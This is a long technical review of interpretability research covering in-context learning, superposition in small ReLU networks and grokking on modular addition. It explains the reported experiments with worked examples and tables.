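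In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it substantially. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their using "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

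The few-shot comparison gives function-vector heads an advantage, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads only for their attention on random tokens. They used different tasks to select and test the heads, which makes the result more convincing, but it would still have been surprising if the function-vector heads had made no difference.

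*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division in three models with 3 billion parameters. In all three, ablating function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did. On ordinary text, the effect of ablating induction heads grew with distance from the start of the text. In two of the models, one that gained layers during training and one that reused layers, it eventually exceeded the effect of ablating function-vector heads.

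#### How the two kinds of head are related

The two kinds of head may also be connected in training. Using saved training checkpoints of the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective one. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout.

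Other studies make the boundary less clear. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern and whose outputs resemble function vectors. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sort words into two classes. It describes some of the heads involved as induction heads that match a class instead of a token. Such heads fit the fuzzy induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. The test with random tokens measures only exact matching, so Yin and Steinhardt's results are strong evidence against literal copying as the main source of few-shot learning but much weaker evidence against the broader hypothesis.

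### Linear regression and gradient descent

The other line of toy experiments used a task that a network cannot solve by copying. Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new input x_q. The experimenter draws a new w for each prompt, so the network has to infer it from the pairs rather than store it during training. Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on such prompts and found that the transformers' predictions were about as accurate as those of least squares, the standard statistical method.

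Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed that the transformers were performing gradient descent. To see how this could work, suppose the current estimate of w is zero and the error to reduce is ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the estimate to η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new input is then

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head without the softmax can calculate exactly this sum. Its query is x_q, its keys are the xᵢ and its values are the ηyᵢ. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.1, the estimate of w after one step is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the prediction is 3, while the correct answer is 6. A second and third layer can each carry out another step, giving predictions of 4.5 and then 5.25. A head that found the most similar input and copied its answer would predict 4 however many layers the network had.

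The proposal interested safety researchers because it would mean that a trained model can run an optimisation process of its own, which they call mesa-optimisation. Olsson and colleagues had seen no evidence of this in their models. The regression experiments showed that a transformer could learn something like mesa-optimisation when trained on a suitable task.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that these experiments differed too much from real language models to settle the matter. The experimenters had trained their networks specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, and their hand-constructed weights had properties that real models' weights lack. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. The two changed the model's output probabilities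 differently, and their relative performance varied with the dataset and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence of the two was still an open hypothesis.

In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested the broader idea that models acquire some learning algorithm in training and apply it to the examples in a prompt. They reported counterexamples in text classification and found more support for the view that models combine tasks they learned in training. Their results make it less likely that models use a general-purpose gradient descent procedure, at least for this kind of task.

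Pretrained models can still do regression. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 on linear and nonlinear functions, and described them as capable regressors. But good predictions don't show which algorithm a model uses. In the example above, least squares gives w = 2 immediately, and gradient descent approaches the same value after enough steps.

### Why induction heads were easier to find

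Induction heads have a distinctive attention pattern that researchers can check for by running one artificial input through a model, but gradient descent has no comparable signature. In a toy regression model, researchers could look for successive estimates of the weights w in the residual stream. When a language model classifies film reviews, nobody knows what w would be or which error the model would be reducing, so researchers have mostly compared outputs.

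The training task also made a difference. The small transformers in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads learned to predict text, like large language models. Text contains many repeated names and phrases, so a model of any size can reduce its loss by copying them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the need to copy produces the heads. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on one version of the random-token test, whereas models with a built-in copying component had four and copied better. Regression networks, by contrast, train only on prompts that each follow an exact linear rule, and a procedure for fitting such a rule is much less useful for predicting ordinary text.

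The claim that large models contain induction heads is also much more modest than the claim that they learn in context by gradient descent, since it requires only that some heads complete repeated sequences. The more ambitious claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has been much harder to establish.

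## More features than dimensions in a small ReLU network, from 2022

Few neurons corresponded to a single clean feature in the language models that Elhage and colleagues had examined by 2022. One possible explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers had suggested this before, but nobody had clearly shown a network doing it. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a network small enough to analyse with school algebra.

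### The model

The input x is the list of n feature values described in the first section, each zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, so the hidden vector h contains only m numbers. Column Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. To read the feature back, the network multiplies h by the same direction, adds a bias and applies the ReLU:

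x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from the other features. If Wᵢ has length 1 and is at right angles to every other column, the reading is exact, but an m-dimensional space can contain at most m directions at right angles to each other.

Training minimises the weighted squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs. The importance Iᵢ represents how much an error in feature i would increase a real network's loss.

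The first experiment used n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. The length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and close to 0 if it does not. When every feature was active on every input (p = 1), the network stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other 15. As Elhage and colleagues lowered p, it began to store more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and other arrangements appeared as p fell further. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Without the final ReLU, the network stored only the m most important features, however rarely features were active.

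### Why a linear network keeps only the top m

Suppose two features share one dimension, with weights +1 and −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then the hidden value h is 0.8. A linear network outputs 0.8 for the first feature, which is right, and −0.8 for the second, which should be zero. So whenever one feature is active, it causes an error in the output for the other.

Let σ² be the variance of each feature, and let the biases correct any error in the averages. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of 2σ², because each output is off by the other feature's value. Storing one feature and always guessing the mean of the other gives a loss of only σ². Shrinking both weights to 1/√2 lowers the loss from sharing to σ², which is its minimum. Making the features rarer scales both losses by the same factor, so it never makes sharing the better option.

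The same holds for any n and m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every linear readout leaves a total error of at least (n − m)σ². A network that stores m features perfectly and drops the rest achieves this minimum. If some features matter more than others, the error is lowest when the network keeps the m most important.

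### Two features in one dimension

The ReLU turns the false reading of −0.8 into zero, so both outputs are correct when only one feature is active.

Errors remain when both features are active. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, each too low by 0.3. In general, both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the average squared error from sharing is p²/3.

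The alternative is to keep one feature and guess the mean of the other, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing and dropping have equal loss at p = 4/7, and sharing is better below that. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 for sharing and about 0.031 for dropping a feature. The gap is large for rare features because the loss from dropping one is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p².

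The threshold of 4/7 is specific to this data. Shi and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1 and compare sharing a dimension with always outputting zero for the dropped feature. Sharing then gives a loss of 2p² and dropping gives a loss of p, so the threshold is 1/2. They also calculate that the best linear readout of the shared dimension explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains nearly all of it as p approaches zero. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network represents well.

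### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues repeated the two-feature experiment over a grid of settings, with p from 1 to 0.01 and the second feature from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. The trained networks used their single dimension to store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and Elhage and colleagues called the switch a phase change.

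We can use the losses worked out above to predict where the boundaries should be. If the second feature is I times as important as the first, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the less important feature gives a loss of (p/3 − p²/4) times its importance. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss as long as neither feature is more than 2/p − 2.5 times as important as the other. This limit is 1.5 at p = 0.5, 17.5 at p = 0.1, and 197.5 at p = 0.01. The change is abrupt because the best value for the second weight jumps from 0 to −1 when the two losses cross.

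This calculation compares a few fixed sets of weights, and training can produce others. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that in some places the best weights shift smoothly as p changes, which explains why the boundaries in the experiment were blurred near the point where all three regions meet. He also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are common and important, the network can give them equal weights of 1/√2 and output their average for both. For independent features, the loss is then p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one feature and outputting its mean. Averaging was better in McGrath's network because it had no bias with which to output the mean.

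Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The Redwood group added that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, so the exact boundaries are specific to this model.

### Pentagons and other shapes

With two hidden dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five feature directions form a regular pentagon. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, and all the directions have length 1, the readings before the ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so they add no error.

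A negative bias can remove positive interference. If the network lengthens every direction until its squared length is 1.45 and sets the biases to −0.45, a feature active at strength 1 gives an output of 1, and the other four outputs are 0. But a feature active at strength 0.5 then gives an output of only 0.28. The best solution is a compromise, and the trained networks had slightly negative biases and slightly longer directions.

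To find such shapes in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For a feature at right angles to all the others, the sum has one nonzero term and Dᵢ = 1. For an opposite pair, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon with sides of equal length, the directions lie at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° from feature i. The squared cosines of these angles are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095, which add up to 2.5. Each feature therefore gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension, and the five together use up both dimensions.

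They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many values of p. The features' dimensionalities did not spread evenly between 0 and 1 but clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
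| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with its top twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electric charges that repel one another will settle on the surface of a sphere. The two problems are similar because, when features are so rare that at most one is active and the directions all have length 1, minimising the interference amounts to spreading points over a sphere.

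A 30-dimensional network divides its space into small blocks at right angles to each other, with a separate shape in each, instead of forming one 30-dimensional shape. Features in different blocks never interfere. For example, five charges on an ordinary sphere settle into a triangle with one point above it and one below. In the network, this arrangement appears as three features with 2/3 of a dimension each and two with 1/2 each, for a total of 3 dimensions.

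Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and that much of it might be peculiar to their model. Making the features unequal distorts it. When they made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. The geometry also depends on the loss. According to Shi and colleagues, a variant with a quadratic objective, which Scherlis and colleagues studied in 2022, tends to form one large shared block, whereas the ReLU network forms small shapes.

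The network can also be difficult to train. With only two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. In larger networks, they saw features jump from one dimensionality to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly each time. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models might consist of many small jumps like these.

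### From directions to neurons

The model so far has no neurons in its hidden layer. Rotating all the columns of W together changes every number in h but leaves the output the same, so there is no reason to expect any one of those numbers to correspond to a feature.

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, making h = ReLU(Wx). Rotation now changes the output, and the features lined up with individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more of the neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate values of p the network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

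This version has a weakness: the network only has to copy its input, so it gains nothing from the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias large enough to keep the input to every ReLU positive, and the ReLUs then do nothing. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by training networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires a ReLU. These networks handled more features than they could have if each neuron had served only one feature.

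### What depends on the set-up

#### A fixed training set

All these networks received fresh inputs throughout training, so they had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network, with two hidden dimensions, on a fixed set of T examples. The examples had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and every example was scaled to length 1.

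When T was small, the columns of W looked randomly scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had memorised the examples, giving each one a direction as if it were a feature. This case is ideal for superposition because two examples never occur at once, which avoids the interference between features that are active together.

With several thousand examples, the network instead arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues also found this pattern in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

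Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and asked what determines when a network switches to features. In his two-dimensional networks, the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set, regardless of p. Changing the penalty on large weights did not affect when it happened. The pattern was less clear with more hidden dimensions. His replication also needed about 20,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference.

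Jermyn also found that a network can mix the two strategies. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network used one of its five directions for that example and the other four for features. Someone looking only for features would not have learned what the fifth direction represented.

#### Counting only the active features

The squared error includes features that are absent from the input, so if x₂ is zero and the network outputs 0.3 for it, the loss goes up. Including them has a large effect on how many features fit.

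Suppose the loss counted only active features, and only one feature was active at a time. Any set of unit-length directions would then give zero loss, even without a ReLU and even if all the directions were the same. The model would reconstruct the active feature correctly, and all the interference would fall on features the loss doesn't count. Any number of features could therefore fit in a single dimension. If several features were active at once, the angles between their directions would matter again, but false readings on inactive features still wouldn't add to the loss.

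The claim that a linear network cannot benefit from superposition therefore depends on the loss as well as the network. For most purposes, the original loss seems closer to what real networks need. A later layer has no direct information about which features are active, so it has to distinguish features that are present from those that only appear to be.

#### Features that occur together

The two-feature calculation assumed that the features are independent, but real features often aren't. For example, fur and ears tend to appear in the same photographs, and a sentence is rarely in both French and Japanese. The table gives the loss for three ways to store two equally important features in one dimension, as a formula and for p = 0.1.

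| How the features occur | Opposite directions | Same direction (average) | Keep one, guess the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | p²/3 = 0.003 | p/3 − p²/4 = 0.031 | p/3 − p²/4 = 0.031 |
| Always together | p/3 = 0.033 | p/12 = 0.008 | p/3 − p²/4 = 0.031 |
| Never together | 0 | p/3 = 0.033 | p/3 − p²/4 = 0.031 |

If the features never occur together, opposite directions are free. If they always do, opposite directions are the worst choice and the network does best to merge the two into one. (The merged reading is not perfect because the features can have different strengths.)

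Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendencies in training. When there was room, their networks placed correlated features at right angles. With less room, the networks placed these features close together, and with even less, merged them. One experiment used six features in three pairs, with the features in each pair always active together. When the pairs were rarely active, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the pairs became active more often, partners merged, and the network ended up doing the same thing as principal component analysis.

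Merging makes interpretability harder, because a researcher who looks for two separate features won't find them. But correlation can make a layer easier to interpret. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles to one another, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe more recent work by Prieto and colleagues (2026), in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another. The small networks in that work formed clusters and rings that resemble structures found in language models and that independent features would not have produced.

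### From a few features to thousands

The pentagon and related arrangements each involve a handful of directions. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same network with 10,000 equally important features. In their main experiment, each feature was active with probability p = 0.005, so about 50 were active on each input.

When the hidden layer was narrow, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. It still involves superposition, because the network represented more than m features at every width they tried. As they widened the layer, the share of features represented grew steadily to 100%, which they call full representation.

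The transition comes from the same trade-off as in the two-feature case. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it exposes it to interference from the other active features. Let a = np be the average number of active features. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference on each feature grows with a and shrinks with m. Guo and colleagues calculate that full representation becomes worthwhile at a width proportional to

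a log(n/a)

when a is large but much smaller than n. With 10,000 features, going from 50 active features to 100 raises this width by a factor of about 1.7. Trained networks matched the prediction well.

Well below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features, so the loss is proportional to a and widening the layer barely helps. Well above it, the error comes from interference, and the loss is proportional to 1/m and grows roughly with the square of a.

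When some features were more frequent than others, the network represented the rarest ones last, which raised the critical width. The overall loss was still lower, because the frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference. These results cover moderately uneven frequencies and only a simple form of correlation. The theory also treats interference as Gaussian noise, so it leaves out fine structure such as the pentagons.

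### Superposition and the loss of large models

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry. One way to test the idea is with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss changes with its size. If interference causes much of the loss, and if the model represents most features, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width.

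Liu and colleagues made this argument in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), first in a toy model and then with language models whose weights are public. Shi and colleagues report that the fitted exponent for the language models was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a theoretical value of 1. At that exponent, doubling the width reduces the width-dependent part of the loss by about 47%, rather than the predicted 50%.

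This is close, but the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and measured overlaps only in the unembedding, the model's final step. They did not measure the layers in between, where most of the features that interest interpretability researchers would be. The prediction also depends on how often features occur. In the toy model, if frequencies fall steeply enough from the most common feature to the rarest, the exponent depends on how steeply they fall and is no longer 1. Token frequencies are in the range where the theory predicts 1.

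Something other than interference could produce an exponent near 1. A stronger test would change the feature statistics or the width and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss. Guo and colleagues cite one result of this sort, from Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width that scales as *a* log(*n*/*a*), the narrow models' loss stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

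### Measuring superposition without known features

In the toy model, counting the represented features only requires looking at W. For a language model, researchers have to estimate the features first. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each latent activates over many inputs and calculate its share qᵢ of the total. The number of effective features is then

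F = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the total and three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

They tested this on 100 toy networks with 20 features and five hidden dimensions. The autoencoders' estimates had a 0.94 correlation with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. For an early MLP layer in Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features. Either figure is more than ten times the number of neurons.

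The count depends on the autoencoder used to obtain it. When the penalty on activations was weak, the count kept growing as Bereska and colleagues made the autoencoder larger, because the autoencoder split single features into several latents. They recommend comparing networks measured in the same way and not relying on the absolute numbers. Autoencoders also recovered under a tenth of the true features in the synthetic tests described in the first section, which is another reason for caution.

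Bereska and colleagues progressively reduced the number of dimensions in transformers that sort or reverse short sequences. The number of effective features per dimension rose to about 1 and stopped there, and with further compression the networks failed at the task. This fits the theory that superposition helps only when features are rare, because these tasks use most of their features on every input.

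Later experiments gave less support to a prediction about adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to make a network fail. An attacker can exploit interference by slightly activating many features that overlap with the target, and in the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition were also the main cause in real networks, training a network to resist attacks should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. With ten classes, the training reduced the number of effective features by up to 60%, but with two classes the number rose to as much as double. Wider networks also tended to gain features where narrow ones lost them. Superposition can make a network vulnerable, but these results are evidence against the idea that robust networks always have less of it.

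### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition began as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, but a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, so not every such neuron is evidence for it. In the first section's example of plural nouns and French text, the two directions were at right angles, yet both neurons responded to both features because the directions were rotated away from the neurons.

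Two features can end up sharing a neuron even in a network with at least as many neurons as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that Shi and colleagues describe. The random starting weights sometimes favour the same neuron for two features, and a penalty that encourages sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep both features on that neuron. By changing the starting weights and training method, however, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer trained toy networks whose neurons each represented one feature, in some cases with no apparent increase in loss.

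Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, can also make neurons more polysemantic, because it encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons as a backup. Yet when Bereska and colleagues applied dropout to small networks, the number of effective features fell by up to half. They suggest that the backup copies took up space that other features could have used. If so, polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls.

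To show superposition in a real layer, researchers therefore have to recover more features from the layer than it has dimensions. Labelling its neurons cannot show this. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from these other causes.

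## Modular addition, from 2022

Modular addition is addition in which numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus N, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. A network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and N − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by N. Researchers first became interested in the task because small networks learn it in an odd way. They then worked out, in unusual detail, the algorithm that one such network had learned.

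### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their most dramatic run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it answered almost all the training questions correctly. On the other half it did little better than chance for 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly perfect accuracy by about a million. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

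The delay depended on how much of the table the network was trained on. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose at about the same time. For the task of combining rearrangements of five items, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method.

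Grokking is much less striking outside such tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for images of digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect is weak and the set-up slightly non-standard.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, the 113-hour clock example from the second section. They concluded that the model places each number on a circle and adds angles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/N, where N = 113.

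A modulus of 5 makes the steps easy to follow. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. For a = 2 and b = 4, the angles are A = 144° and B = 288°. The embedding stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which gives (−0.809, 0.588) for 2 and (0.309, −0.951) for 4. The network then needs the cosine and sine of the total angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.250 + 0.559 = 0.309

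sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.182 + 0.769 = 0.951

The angle A + B corresponds to the point at 72°, which is the position of the number 1. To score a candidate answer c at angle C, the network multiplies cos(A + B) by cos C and sin(A + B) by sin C, then adds the products to get cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(2π(6 − c)/5).

| Candidate c | Angle | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.309 |
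| 1 | 72° | 1 |
| 2 | 144° | 0.309 |
| 3 | 216° | −0.809 |
| 4 | 288° | −0.809 |

The scoring step is a weighted sum, like most of a network's operations, so it is easier to compute than products such as cos A cos B. Attention heads can compute some of these products because they multiply a value by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that did this, each for a single frequency. The other two heads mainly amplified the embeddings, so the MLP layer must have produced the products for the remaining frequencies.

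#### Why one frequency is not enough

With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the right answer still has a logit of 1, but the answers on either side of it have logits of cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, only about 0.0015 lower. Choosing another frequency does not widen this gap. At k = 14, the wrong answers with the highest logits are 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113, and their logits are lower by the same 0.0015.

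However, the wrong answers that score nearly as high as the right one differ between frequencies. At k = 35, the answer 8 away has a logit of −0.990. The transformer used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 away, would score about 2.6.

A network with one frequency could instead multiply all its logits by a large number. To put the right answer's logit ahead by 10, it would need a factor of about 6,500, whereas a network with five frequencies needs a factor of only about 4. Weight decay penalises the large weights needed for a factor of 6,500.

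### Finding and testing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table. The residual stream was 128 numbers wide and the MLP layer had 512 neurons. They found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at frequencies 1 to 56. For the embedding, the calculation takes three lines:

```python
embed = model.W_E[:113]                        # (113, 128)
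waves = torch.fft.rfft(embed, dim=0)           # (57, 128)
size = torch.linalg.vector_norm(waves, dim=1)  # one per frequency
```

In the trained network's embedding, only six frequencies stood out, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. If the embedding had no periodic structure, its components at all frequencies would be similar in size.

The activations had the same structure. Nanda and colleagues computed every neuron's value for all 12,769 inputs and took the Fourier transform of each neuron's grid of values. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The weights from the neurons to the logits used almost exactly ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Projecting the MLP activations onto these directions closely approximated the cosine and sine of the total angle. A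 weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(A + B − C) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

The researchers used ablation to test whether the network depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70% from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the other components were slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

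These tests are strong evidence that the network uses the five frequencies to produce its answer, but weaker evidence about how it multiplies the waves, because different methods could produce similar waves in the logits.

Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, also used waves, but with three or four key frequencies each. One network had 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which appeared in the first network. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) successfully applied a similar test to models that learned modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. Keeping only the mean and five Fourier components of the MLP activations preserved the models' performance, and the models needed those components to perform well.

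### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they defined two measures to look for them in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, and it measures how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies, and it measures how well the network can still perform through memorization.

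| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) In the first period, the network memorised its training examples. In the second, it gradually came to rely on the rotation method for the same examples, although its test results didn't reflect this. Its test results jumped only in the third period, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rotation method on new inputs.

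Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) of why the general method replaces memorising. Memorising needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the general method does not, so memorising should need smaller weights than the general method when the training set is small enough. The theory predicted that a network that had grokked would stop generalising if it continued training on too few examples, and that a network trained on a set near the threshold size might generalise late and only partially. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

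Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

A researcher can calculate the progress measures only after finishing training and identifying the key frequencies. The measures do not predict when the jump will come, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method that does.

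Parts of the solution may exist even in networks that never generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines ReLU MLPs whose input weights resemble square waves. A wave's phase is the position of its peak, and the phases in the trained networks added up as the rotation method requires. This largely held even when so many training labels were wrong that the networks scored 0.40%. Idealised networks built from their phases scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present, which is a little too strong because the researchers supplied the rest of the algorithm when they built the idealised networks. The original networks contained useful phases but could not use them to answer correctly.

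### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the rotation method the Clock and asked whether networks always learn it. For addition modulo 59, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. The second network could not multiply waves by varying its attention. It still learned the task perfectly and arranged its numbers in circles, but it used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

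The Pizza starts with the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. In the example with modulus 5, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.18), which lies at 216° from the centre. Doubling this angle gives 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of the right answer, 1. In general, the midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

so its direction is half the total angle. If the first factor is negative, the midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, but doubling the angle cancels this difference.

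The network can double the angle using the approximation cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|. ReLU neurons can easily compute an absolute value, as the two-neuron network in the second section did, so the Pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

Its weakness is that the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are exactly at the centre, though the sums are 8 and 10. The logits of the two algorithms differ by the same factor that shrinks the midpoint:

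Clock: cos(A + B − C)

Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

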